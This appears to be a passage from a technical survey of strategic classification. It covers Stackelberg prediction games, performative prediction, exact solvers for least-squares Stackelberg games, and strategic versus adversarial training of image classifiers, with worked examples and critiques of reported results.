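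"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" (2021) proves that a learner who can choose how often to update can steer the process to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the learner leads or to the one in which the people supplying the data lead. It also finds standard learning problems in which both sides are better off when those people lead. Leading is at least as good as moving simultaneously if the follower has only one best response, but following may be even better.

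This can happen in a small regression problem. People have a feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and each person's true value is $x$. They want high predictions, and all of them raise their feature by $s$, which reduces each person's gain by $s^2/2$. The learner predicts $w(x+s)$. Its mean squared error is $(w-1)^2+w^2s^2$, and the people's average gain is $ws-s^2/2$.

| Order of play | Weight $w$ | Shift $s$ | Learner's error | People's gain |
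|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.289 | 0.174 |
| Simultaneous moves (Nash) | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.233 |
| People lead | 0.805 | 0.492 | 0.195 | 0.275 |

When the learner leads, it keeps the weight low to discourage people from shifting their feature. If the people lead instead, they shift it less, because a larger shift makes the feature less useful and the learner then gives it less weight. This restraint lets the learner rely on the feature more, which also benefits the people. Both sides do better in the last row than in the other two.

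If the learner could also subtract a constant from its predictions, it could cancel the shift and would make no error in any order of play. The people would still prefer to lead, because they would leave the feature alone, knowing that the learner would cancel any shift. As followers, they would shift the feature by 1, which would lower their payoff by 0.5 and bring no benefit.

Neither side needs to know the other's cost function for this. A learner who updates slowly can try a slightly different weight, wait for people to respond, and compare the errors. Lowering $w$ from 0.68 to 0.67 reduces the error from 0.316 to 0.310 once people have responded, so the learner keeps lowering $w$. This relaxes the 2011 Stackelberg game's requirement that the learner know the sender's costs in advance, but each trial takes time and exposes the learner to real errors.

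Letting the people lead produces a gain only if they take into account how their shift affects the weight. A group that acts or learns together can do this. If ten thousand applicants each choose their own shift, none of them moves the weight noticeably, so each shifts by $w$ and the outcome is the one in the Nash row, the worst of the three for the learner. The same holds for a spam campaign that makes up a negligible part of the mail a filter learns from.

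### Stable and optimal models

Many organisations retrain their models on recent data without considering who leads. In the same example, a learner who starts at $w=1$ sees people shift by 1 and refits the model to $w=0.5$. People then shift by 0.5, and the next fit is $w=0.8$. The weights that follow are 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and they eventually settle at 0.682.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this process for any model whose use changes the data. Let $D(w)$ be the distribution of the data when the learner uses $w$. A stable model $w_S$ is the best one for the data that it gives rise to, while an optimal model $w_O$ has the lowest loss once the data have responded:

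$$w_S\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{D(w_S)}\big[\ell(w)\big]\qquad\qquad w_O\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{D(w)}\big[\ell(w)\big]$$

In the definition of $w_S$, the data stay fixed while the learner compares models, but in the definition of $w_O$, they change with each model the learner considers. If the data come from people who best-respond to the model, a stable model is the learner's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, and an optimal model is the learner's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

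Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Suppose the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the model $w$, the loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$ in $w$, and its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data or the model. Retraining then converges whenever $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. If the loss itself also changes by at most $M$ for each unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within $2M\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, so retraining is nearly optimal when the data hardly react.

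When the data react strongly to the learner's choice of weight, the stable and optimal weights can be far apart, and retraining does not reveal the gap. In the example, the stable weight is 0.682 and the optimal weight is 0.590. On data that people produced in response to the stable weight, the optimal weight has an error of 0.330, compared with 0.318 for the stable one, so a learner who tests the optimal weight on recent data will reject it. Its error falls to 0.289 only after the learner has used it and people have adjusted.

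## Exact solutions for squared loss, 2020 to 2026

The 2011 Stackelberg method may stop at a local solution and miss a better model. *Optimal learning from verified training data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) identifies a special case of the game that a computer can solve globally. As in the Bayesian regression game, the learner fits a linear regression, both players have squared loss, and the data provider wants the prediction for data point $i$ to be $z_i$ instead of the true value $y_i$. For example, a health insurance applicant with medical costs $y_i$ may want the insurer to predict a lower figure, $z_i$.

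### The provider's reply

The provider has the same cost function as in the Bayesian game, but the learner now knows the cost factor, $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the transformation cost. Once the learner has committed to weights $w$, the provider's reply is

$$\dot x_i=x_i-\frac{w^{\top}x_i-z_i}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Write $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$. The model's prediction on the changed data is then

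$$w^{\top}\dot x_i=\frac{\alpha z_i+w^{\top}x_i}{1+\alpha}$$

Let $X$ be the table with one row of features per data point, and let $y$ and $z$ be the lists of true and desired values. The learner has to solve

$$\min_w\ \left\|\frac{\alpha z+Xw}{1+\alpha}-y\right\|^2\qquad\text{where}\quad\alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}$$

Bishop and colleagues explain that the prediction is a weighted average of the provider's desired value, $z$, and the model's prediction on the original data. Larger model weights bring the average closer to $z$, because the provider can then move the prediction with a smaller change to the features. If the model weights are very large, the prediction is almost exactly $z$ whatever the features are, and the learner's error approaches $\|z-y\|^2$.

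### Bisection with semidefinite programs

The objective is not convex in $w$, since $\alpha$ grows with the square of the weights and appears in the denominator. Bishop and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a separate variable and write the error as a fraction, $N(w,\alpha)/(1+\alpha)^2$, with

$$N(w,\alpha)=\|\alpha z+Xw-(1+\alpha)y\|^2$$

They then guess a value $q$ for the smallest possible error and compute

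$$F(q)=\min_{w,\alpha}\ N(w,\alpha)-q(1+\alpha)^2\qquad\text{where}\quad\alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}$$

If $F(q)$ is negative, some model has an error below $q$, so the guess $q$ was too high. If $F(q)$ is positive, the guess was too low. The right value lies between 0 and $\|y\|^2$, the error of a model with all weights at zero. Bisection tests the midpoint of this interval, discards half and repeats until the interval is short enough.

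Computing $F(q)$ is a non-convex problem because the pairs $(w,\alpha)$ that satisfy the constraint form a curved surface. A theorem called the S-lemma avoids this difficulty. The version that Bishop and colleagues use applies to two quadratic functions $f$ and $h$, where $h$ is positive at some points and negative at others. It states that $f$ is non-negative wherever $h=0$ exactly when some number $\lambda$ makes $f+\lambda h$ non-negative everywhere. This replaces a condition on the curved surface with one on the whole space, which a computer can check with a single matrix.

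The result is a semidefinite program, which optimizes a linear objective over variables that must keep a matrix $M$ positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^{\top}Mv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. These matrices form a convex set, so any local optimum is also global. The method requires a lot of computation because each bisection step solves its own semidefinite program, and a typical run takes about 30 steps.

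### One program instead of thirty

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed the bisection by applying the S-lemma to the original fraction. The smallest possible error is the largest number $\mu$ for which some $\lambda$ satisfies

$$N(w,\alpha)-\mu(1+\alpha)^2+\lambda\Big(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}-\alpha\Big)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for all }w\text{ and }\alpha$$

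The left-hand side is quadratic in $w$ and $\alpha$, so the condition again requires one matrix to be positive semidefinite. The solver now finds the error along with $\lambda$, so a single semidefinite program replaces the whole series.

That program still contains a matrix with two more rows than there are features. Wang and colleagues choose coordinates in which the matrix has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and in the last row and column. The constraint on the matrix then reduces to one small inequality per coordinate, plus one that links them all. This turns the problem into a second-order cone program, in which the objective is linear and each constraint limits the length of a vector to at most the value of a linear expression. The work in each round of the solver now grows in proportion to the number of features, rather than to the cube of that number as in the semidefinite program.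 However, finding the coordinates requires calculating all the eigenvectors of a matrix with about one row per feature, which on large problems takes longer than solving the program.

### From a fraction to a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided the eigenvectors with a change of variables:

$$\tilde w=\frac{2}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}\,w\qquad\qquad\tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}$$

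Since $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$, the new variables always lie on a sphere of radius 1:

$$\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=\frac{4\alpha+(\alpha-1)^2}{(\alpha+1)^2}=1$$

The substitution also removes the fraction, because $\alpha/(1+\alpha)=(1+\tilde\alpha)/2$ and $w/(1+\alpha)=\tfrac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}\tilde w$. The learner's problem becomes

$$\min_{\tilde w,\,\tilde\alpha}\ \left\|\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w+\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}z-\Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\right\|^2\qquad\text{where}\quad\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$$

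This is ordinary least squares, except that the solution has to lie on the sphere. To recover the model, the learner computes $w=\sqrt\gamma\,\tilde w/(1-\tilde\alpha)$.

The change of variables is a stereographic projection, which mapmakers use to relate a globe to a flat map. Zero weights correspond to the south pole, and infinitely large weights correspond to the north pole, $\tilde\alpha=1$. Wang and colleagues therefore have to assume that a best model with finite weights exists. This assumption can fail when the provider wants accurate predictions ($z=y$). In that case, if no linear model fits the original data exactly, the learner always gains from larger weights, because they let the provider correct the prediction with smaller changes to the data.

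### Telling the global solution from a local one

The squared error is a convex function, but a sphere is not a convex set, so local solutions can still occur. To see how the computer can recognise the global one, write $r=(\tilde w,\tilde\alpha)$ and expand the squared error as $r^{\top}Hr+2g^{\top}r$ plus a constant. Here $H=K^{\top}K$ and $g=K^{\top}(z/2-y)$, and $K$ is the table $\tfrac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X$ with $\tfrac12z$ added as a last column. A point $r$ on the sphere is globally optimal exactly when there is a number $\lambda$ such that

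$$(H+\lambda I)\,r=-g\qquad\text{and}\qquad H+\lambda I\ \text{is positive semidefinite}$$

These conditions are sufficient because $\lambda(\|r\|^2-1)$ is zero on the sphere, so adding it to the error doesn't change the error there. If $H+\lambda I$ is positive semidefinite, the new function is convex over the whole space. Its gradient at $r$ is zero by the equation on the left, so $r$ minimizes it over the whole space and therefore minimizes the error on the sphere.

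Take two data points with one feature each and $\gamma=4$. The first has $x=1$, $y=1$ and $z=2$, and the second has $x=2$, $y=2$ and $z=3$. The total squared error has two local minima:

| Weight $w$ | Total squared error | $\lambda$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $H+\lambda I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.881 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| −7.46 | 0.174 | −0.074 | −0.043 |

A method that starts at $w=-2$ and only moves downhill ends at −7.46. The equation holds there too, but the eigenvalue is negative, so the point fails the second condition.

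Wang and colleagues solve the problem with a Krylov method. It searches the space spanned by $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and so on, adding one direction at a time and solving a small sphere problem at each stage. The method only multiplies the data table by vectors, so it can skip every zero entry. For accuracy $\varepsilon$, the theoretical running time is proportional to the number of non-zero entries divided by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also tried a Newton method that moves along the surface of the sphere, but it is not guaranteed to find a global solution.

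Wei and colleagues keep two copies of the solution, $r$ and $s$, and a running correction $v$. They repeat three steps, where $\eta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the copies attract each other:

$$r\leftarrow\Big(H+\frac\eta2I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\frac\eta2(s+v)-g\Big)\qquad s\leftarrow\frac{r-v}{\|r-v\|}\qquad v\leftarrow v+s-r$$

The first step fits the data while ignoring the sphere, the second rescales the result to length 1, and the third records how much the copies still differ. The matrix in the first step never changes, so the computer can factor it once into a triangular matrix and its transpose. Each round then takes little computation.

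They state that every limit point of these steps is globally optimal, but their argument uses only the gradient conditions and omits the requirement on $H+\lambda I$. The example above is a counterexample. Starting from $w=-5$ and $v=0$ with $\eta=50$, which is within the range they tried, the steps converge to −7.46. In their tests on real data, the errors agreed with those of the second-order cone program to within 0.01%, so the problem does not seem to have arisen there. A user can guard against it by checking the smallest eigenvalue at the end.

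### Running times

Two sets of artificial data allow a comparison across the papers. The dense set has 1,000 data points with 2,000 features, and $\gamma=0.01$. The sparse set has 15,000 data points with 30,000 features, of which only one entry in 10,000 is non-zero, and $\gamma=0.1$. The times are in seconds, and the year is that of the paper reporting them:

| Method | Dense, 2021 | Dense, 2022 | Dense, 2026 | Sparse, 2022 | Sparse, 2026 |
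|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 7,496 | – | – | – | – |
| One semidefinite program | 178 | – | – | – | – |
| Second-order cone program | 0.78 | 2.44 | 0.47 | 991 | 342 |
| Sphere, Krylov method | – | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| Sphere, alternating steps | – | – | 0.25 | – | 0.68 |

The 2021 and 2022 experiments ran on the same type of processor. On the dense problem, the time fell from about two hours to 0.06 seconds, a factor of roughly 125,000.

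The 2021 paper's headline speedup of more than 20,000 times over bisection excludes the 0.4 seconds needed to compute the eigenvectors. Including that time, as the table does, reduces the speedup to about 9,700 times. The 2022 paper's headline speedup of more than 26,000 times over the second-order cone program comes from the sparse set, where the average data point has only three non-zero features. On dense data with 20,000 points and 10,000 features, the cone program took 114 seconds and the paper's method took 6.1, a speedup of 19 times.

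The latest advance is the least certain. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the Krylov method took 1.35 seconds on the sparse problem, compared with 0.04 seconds in 2022, even though they used a newer computer. Their own method was twice as fast as this rerun but took 18 times as long as the 2022 run. When they increased the number of data points to 90,000, the Krylov method was faster in their tests too, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0 for their method.

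These differences hardly matter for small problems. One standard test set describes 1,599 red wines by 11 features, and even a semidefinite program can be solved quickly on data with so few features.

### Accuracy on real data

Bishop and colleagues tested their method on the medical costs of 1,338 people, which range from 1,000 to 63,000 dollars. Each person wants a prediction 100 dollars below the true cost in one version and 300 dollars below it in the other. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the data, let simulated data providers change the rest, and repeated this for each tenth and for many values of $\gamma$. The exact solution had a lower error at every value of $\gamma$ tested than both ridge regression and the 2011 formulation, which they solved with a local method. In the 300-dollar version, for $\gamma$ above 0.5, its predictions were on average at least 120 dollars closer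 to the true costs than those of ridge regression.

The local method behaved erratically as $\gamma$ increased. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020), one reviewer called this baseline "suspiciously bad" and asked whether the researchers had run it properly, but later wrote that their response had settled the point. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 on the wine data, where producers want a score of at least 6 or at least 8. Bisection, the semidefinite program and the second-order cone program had the same error, which was lower than that of the other two methods. The ranking was the same for the medical costs and for the sale prices of 372 residential buildings.

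The size of these gains depends on an unrealistic feature of the tests. The simulated applicants know their true medical costs and want a prediction exactly 100 dollars lower. The formula for the reply shows that a learner with very large weights would get predictions close to $z$, and so be wrong by only about 100 dollars, however little age or smoking status reveals about the costs. In effect, the learner can infer the true costs from the provider's reply. Ridge regression makes less use of this because it keeps the weights small, which may explain part of its disadvantage. A real applicant who doesn't know next year's medical bill could not supply that information.

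### What "exact" covers

These methods find the best weights for the game only if the model is linear, both losses are squared, the transformation cost is the squared distance, and features can take any value. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the analysis would extend beyond linear regression, and the meta-review called the setting "fairly narrow".

The algebra imposes two further restrictions. All providers must have the same $\gamma$. Otherwise each data point has its own denominator, $1+\|w\|^2/\gamma_i$, and no single substitution removes them all. The learner's objective also cannot include a regulariser, because adding the usual penalty on $\|w\|^2$ and multiplying through by $(1+\alpha)^2$ produces a cubic term, and the S-lemma applies only to quadratic functions. This limits the method's use on data with more features than data points, where a learner would normally want such a penalty.

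The learner must also know $\gamma$ and every $z_i$ in the training sample. Bishop and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to know in advance what providers want. In 2021, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the thresholds that the wine producers aim for, and the exact methods still had the lowest errors. By their description, however, the learner still knew the altered goals, so the test doesn't show what happens when the learner is wrong about $z$.

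A solution that is exact for the sample may still be inaccurate for new data. *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies artificial data with normally distributed features, goals and noise. It concludes that the learned weights approach the true ones as the number of data points grows, assuming that the number of features grows in proportion. In ordinary least squares with a fixed level of noise, the total error in the weights does not vanish under that assumption, so the result probably needs a stronger condition.

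### Training data or later data

The papers differ on which data the provider changes. Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game concerns test data generated in response to the model. Bishop and colleagues also assume that providers change only the data that arrive after training, and their learner trains on a small sample that it has verified, perhaps at some expense. Wei and colleagues instead describe a provider who manipulates the training data after seeing the model, and the 2021 and 2022 papers also describe altered training data.

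All four papers minimise the same objective, and in all of them $X$ stands for the original features, but the wording affects which data a user should enter. If a company trains on records that customers have already adjusted to its previous model, entering them as $X$ counts the manipulation twice. In the earlier one-point example, the provider responds to an ordinary model by moving $x$ from 1 to 4/3. A learner that mistakes 4/3 for the original value chooses a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.732, and its squared error is 0.029 instead of 0.

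If the model's assumptions hold, the learner can undo the earlier change. For a previous model with weights $w_0$, the provider's gradient condition gives

$$x_i=\dot x_i+\frac{w_0^{\top}\dot x_i-z_i}{\gamma}\,w_0$$

In the example, this returns $x=1$. The correction divides by $\gamma$, so when $\gamma$ is small and changes carry little penalty for the provider, a small error in the assumed $z_i$ causes a large error in the recovered features.

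## Image classifiers facing attackers with goals, 2023 to 2025

The exact methods for squared loss assume that the learner knows which prediction every data provider wants. Research on image classifiers began with an attacker who has no such preference and gains equally from any mistake. The classifier is a neural network with weights $w$. It gives an image $x$ a score $f_{w,j}(x)$ for each class $j$ and predicts the class $h_w(x)$ with the highest score. An attacker can often change the prediction by adding a pattern $\delta$ that is too faint for people to notice. Adversarial training prepares the network for the worst such pattern:

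$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\{h_w(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the pattern. In most of the experiments below, the attacker can change each colour value (0 to 255) by at most 8. The game is zero-sum up to a constant. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for instance, defines the attacker's utility as one minus the defender's accuracy.

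Preparing a classifier for every possible mistake lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, measured this loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the standard network ResNet18 classified 93.1% of unaltered test images correctly, but none of the attacked ones. After adversarial training, it reached 79.8% on unaltered images and 45.5% under attack. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but in *VanillaBench* (2026) the ten most robust models in each comparison are still 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the median ordinary model.

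Two groups have argued for different non-zero-sum games instead. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Pappas and colleagues still assume an attacker who wants to cause any error, but give the two players different loss functions for computational reasons, while Ehrenberg and her co-authors change the attacker's goal.

### One goal, two losses

As in the earlier games, both players in practice replace the error count with a smooth substitute, here the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With base-2 logarithms, it is at least 1 whenever the network is wrong, because the correct class then has a probability of at most one half. The average cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. If the average is 0.1, the network misclassifies at most 10% of the images.

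An attacker has no such assurance, because raising an upper bound on the error need not cause an error. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with a many-class problem. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two outputs. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 11%, one wrong class has 9% and the other eight have 10% each, so the prediction is still correct, although the cross-entropy is 3.18. In the second, the correct class has 49% and one wrong class has 51%, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 1.03. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy picks the first output and fails. With more classes, the first loss can grow without limit, while the second stays close to 1.

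This example leaves open whether an attacker could reach both outputs from a real image. Robey and colleagues also construct a small classifier for which the attacker can reach both. The image has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the three classes have scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and the attacker can move the image by a distance of up to 0.8. At the starting point $(0,-1)$, the first class, which is the correct one, wins with a score of 1 against 0 and 0. Maximising the cross-entropy moves the image to $(0,-0.2)$, where the first class still wins by 0.2. A diagonal move to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ would make the third class win, by 0.57 to 0.43. The cross-entropy is higher after the failed attack because the correct class then has a probability of 38%, compared with 40% after the successful one.

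Robey and colleagues therefore let the learner keep the cross-entropy, $\ell_L$, and give the attacker the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_L\big(f_w(x+\delta^*),y\big)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_{w,j}(x+\delta)-f_{w,y}(x+\delta)\big]$$

The attack succeeds if the largest possible margin is positive, and no allowed change can fool the network if it is negative. Maximising the margin is therefore equivalent to maximising the error, and a computer can do it by following the margin's slope. The attack algorithm does this separately for each wrong class and keeps the largest margin it finds. The equivalence holds only if the algorithm finds the largest possible margin, and with a neural network it may stop at a smaller one.

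When used to test nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models, the new attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, in about a fifth of the time. Weak attacks make defences look better than they are. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that Croce and Hein retested 49 defences with AutoAttack in 2020 and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with drops of more than 10 points for 13 of them.

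Training against the new attack had a different benefit. In ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under attack tends to peak soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then decline as training goes on, a problem known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues tested each ResNet-18 at its peak, as judged on held-out images, and again at the end of training. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under whichever of their five attacks did the most damage:

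| Training method | Unaltered images, at peak | Under attack, at peak | Under attack, at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Margin attack, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| Margin attack, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training. At their peaks, all the networks are about equally robust, so a learner who stops training at the right moment gains little from the new attack. The new attack's advantage is that robustness hardly declines after the peak. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's corrected loss. But their attacker also searches in nine directions at every step instead of one, so part of the improvement may come from the more thorough search. The extra searching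 also makes training considerably slower.

### Attackers who want particular mistakes

To the attacker of Robey and colleagues, every error is worth the same. Ehrenberg and her co-authors point out that someone who tampers with road signs gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from confusing two signs about turning. A seller on an online market wants a photograph to make the product look better, not worse. They describe such goals with a utility $u_G(y,y')$ between 0 and 1, which is what the attacker gains when the network assigns an image of class $y$ to class $y'$. The attacker gains nothing from a correct prediction, so $u_G(y,y)=0$. Its best response to a network is

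$$\delta_u\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ u_G\big(y,h_w(x+\delta)\big)$$

The learner may not know the utility exactly but can name a set $U$ of plausible ones. Strategic training minimises the error against the worst attacker in that set:

$$\min_w\ \max_{u_G\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h_w(x+\delta_u)\ne y\}\big]$$

If $U$ contains every possible utility, this is adversarial training. The set then includes an attacker who gains 1 from every wrong class and so causes an error whenever an allowed change can cause one. No other attacker in the set can do more damage. With a smaller set, the game is no longer zero-sum, because some errors hurt the learner without benefiting any plausible attacker.

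The lowest errors that a learner can achieve in the three settings have a fixed order:

$$\text{clean}\ \le\ \text{strategic}\ \le\ \text{adversarial}$$

Strategic error cannot exceed adversarial error, since removing attackers from the set never makes the worst remaining one more harmful. Clean error cannot exceed strategic error if attackers who can't reach a profitable class leave the image alone, because every attack then either causes a mistake or leaves the image unchanged. This order holds for the best network in each setting. Like the equilibrium bounds discussed earlier, it does not limit the error that an attacker outside the set can cause.

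A large set of utilities could require a separate attack for each one, but training against one attacker in the set often protects against all the others. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Ehrenberg and colleagues considered attackers who gain only by crossing between the two categories, such as turning a dog into a truck, and attackers who gain only within a category, such as turning a dog into a cat. Training against an attacker who gains from any class in the other category protects against every cross-category attacker, and the same holds within categories. For stability, they also replaced the attacker's target with a random class in 10% of cases, so training included some attacks with goals outside the assumed set.

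### When the assumption is right

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on about 50,000 photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. They divided the signs by shape into circular ones, which mostly prohibit or require something, and triangular ones, which warn. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18 in per cent, where the hostile attacker is the one who gains from any error:

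| Data and training | Unaltered | Within-category attacker | Cross-category attacker | Hostile attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, strategic (within) | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, strategic (cross) | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Road signs, ordinary | 96.6 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Road signs, strategic (within) | 92.0 | 64.9 | – | 61.7 |
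| Road signs, strategic (cross) | 92.0 | – | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| Road signs, adversarial | 90.9 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 53.9 |

On CIFAR-10, a learner that knows the attacker wants to cross categories, turning animals into vehicles or vehicles into animals, gains 6.0 points of accuracy under attack and 5.3 points on unaltered images. A learner that knows the attacker stays within a category gains only 2.9 points under attack and loses 0.9 on unaltered images. The gains differ because the cross-category attacker's profitable classes are harder to reach, even though it has slightly more of them (4.8 on average, compared with 4.2). *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 almost never turned vehicles into animals. A hostile attacker therefore mostly causes confusions within a category. These are the hardest part of the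 defence, and a learner can ignore them if the attacker crosses categories but not if it stays within one.

The road-sign results look better, but they depend on the batch size used in training. Ehrenberg and colleagues used batches of 32 images for strategic training and 64 for adversarial training, because each method worked poorly with the other's setting. With batches of 64 for both, the within-category gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 1.6, while the cross-category gain is still 5.4. In the table, the within-category network also beats the adversarially trained one against the hostile attacker, by 61.7% to 53.9%. This could not happen if adversarial training had found the best network for that attacker, so some of the apparent value of knowing the attacker's goal comes from comparison with a poorly trained network.

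The competitor on CIFAR-10 was not especially strong either. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists methods from 2020 and 2023 that reach 50.1% and 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with a similar network, while the adversarially trained network of Ehrenberg and colleagues reached 45.5% under a simpler attack. Better adversarial training might narrow the gap, although strategic training could probably incorporate the same improvements.

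The comparison also mixes the two senses of "non-zero-sum". The simulated strategic attacker raises the probability of a profitable class, whereas the simulated hostile attacker lowers the probability of the correct one, and Robey and colleagues showed that such a choice of loss matters on its own. Results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 categories, hint at how much. Almost every wrong class lies in another category, so learning that the attacker crosses categories gives the classifier very little information. Accordingly, accuracy against that attacker rose only from 25.6% to 26.2%. Yet accuracy on unaltered images rose from 55.5% to 62.6%, which is hard to attribute to so little information.

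More specific knowledge of the attacker's goals brought larger gains. In another test, the attacker had exactly one profitable class for each true class, and the learner knew which. Strategic training raised average accuracy against such attackers from 68.6% to 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5% to 76.4% on CIFAR-100. The last figure is suspicious because the same networks classified only 53.9% of unaltered images correctly, which means the attack was helping them. This is probably because the simulated attacker chooses its target based on the true class and alters the image even when the attack fails. The network can then learn to infer the true class from the alteration, much as the insurer in the previous section could infer medical costs from the applicants' replies.

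In these tests the attacker gains only when the learner errs. But the two can also share an interest. For example, if the network classifies a product in good condition as poor, the seller may alter the photograph to correct the error. Ehrenberg and colleagues simulated such preferences by ranking the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random and letting attackers gain from any class ranked above the true one. Strategic training reached 61.0% and adversarial training 58.5%.

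### When the assumption is wrong

Against a hostile attacker, the ranking on CIFAR-10 reverses. The cross-category network drops to 33.4%, 12.1 points below adversarial training, and the within-category network drops to 40.7%, 4.8 points below. The cross-category network gains 6.0 points when the assumption is right, so it does better than adversarial training on attacked images, on average, only if the assumption is more than about two thirds likely to be right. For the within-category network, the threshold is about 62%. Both calculations leave out unaltered images, where the cross-category network has an advantage whatever the attackers want.

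An attacker who knows what the learner assumed can target the classes left undefended. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with VGG, another standard network. Within-category attacks reduced the cross-category network's accuracy to 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for the adversarially trained network. Cross-category attacks reduced the within-category network's accuracy to 48.5%, compared with 56.8% for the adversarially trained one. A learner who prepares for hard-to-stop attacks and meets easier ones therefore loses much less accuracy than one who does the reverse, presumably because defending against the hard attacks also gives some protection against the easy ones.

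The same test confirms Robey and colleagues' concern about weak attackers. The supposedly hostile attack left the cross-category VGG network with 25.0% accuracy, while the attack aimed only at undefended classes left it with 23.8%. An attacker who profits from any error could have used the narrower attack, so 25.0% overstates the network's robustness. Other accuracies under attack in these experiments may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

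To hedge against a wrong assumption about the attacker, Ehrenberg and colleagues trained against the assumed attacker most of the time and against randomly chosen others for the rest. Each attacker had a single profitable class per true class. Mixing attackers in this way minimises an average loss, as in the Bayesian games described earlier, instead of the loss against the worst attacker in a set. When the assumption was right, strategic training outperformed adversarial training even if 80% of the training was against other attackers. When the assumption was wrong and the network faced the most harmful single-target attacker, mixing reduced the damage, but adversarial training still performed better, even when all the strategic training was against attackers with random targets.

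Getting the exact target wrong did less harm when the learner had the type of attacker right. Ehrenberg and colleagues repeated the test with a learner that assumed the easiest attacker to resist but faced the most harmful cross-category attacker. The learner initially did worse than adversarial training, but the gap closed quickly as they mixed in other goals, and the learner did slightly better once those goals made up about 70% of the mix. Relying on rough knowledge of the attacker's goal was therefore safer than relying on a precise guess.

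Even exact knowledge of the attacker's goal may not help the learner. In one experiment, each class had two profitable targets, and the attacker preferred the one that was harder to reach. Training against exactly this attacker gave 57.4% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for adversarial training. Accuracy reached 60.6% when the simulated attacker tried for any error after both targets had failed. A learner apparently does better when it adds its knowledge of the goal to a general defence than when it relies on that knowledge alone.

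Learners might also infer goals from past attacks. When Ehrenberg and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, the attacks succeeded, so the predicted class always matched the target. When they attacked a robust network with one target per class, the predicted class matched the target in only 54.2% of the misclassified cases. Comparing each alteration with simulated attacks on every class identified the target every time, but this requires the original image and a good imitation of the attacker's method, and a platform that receives only the altered photograph has neither.

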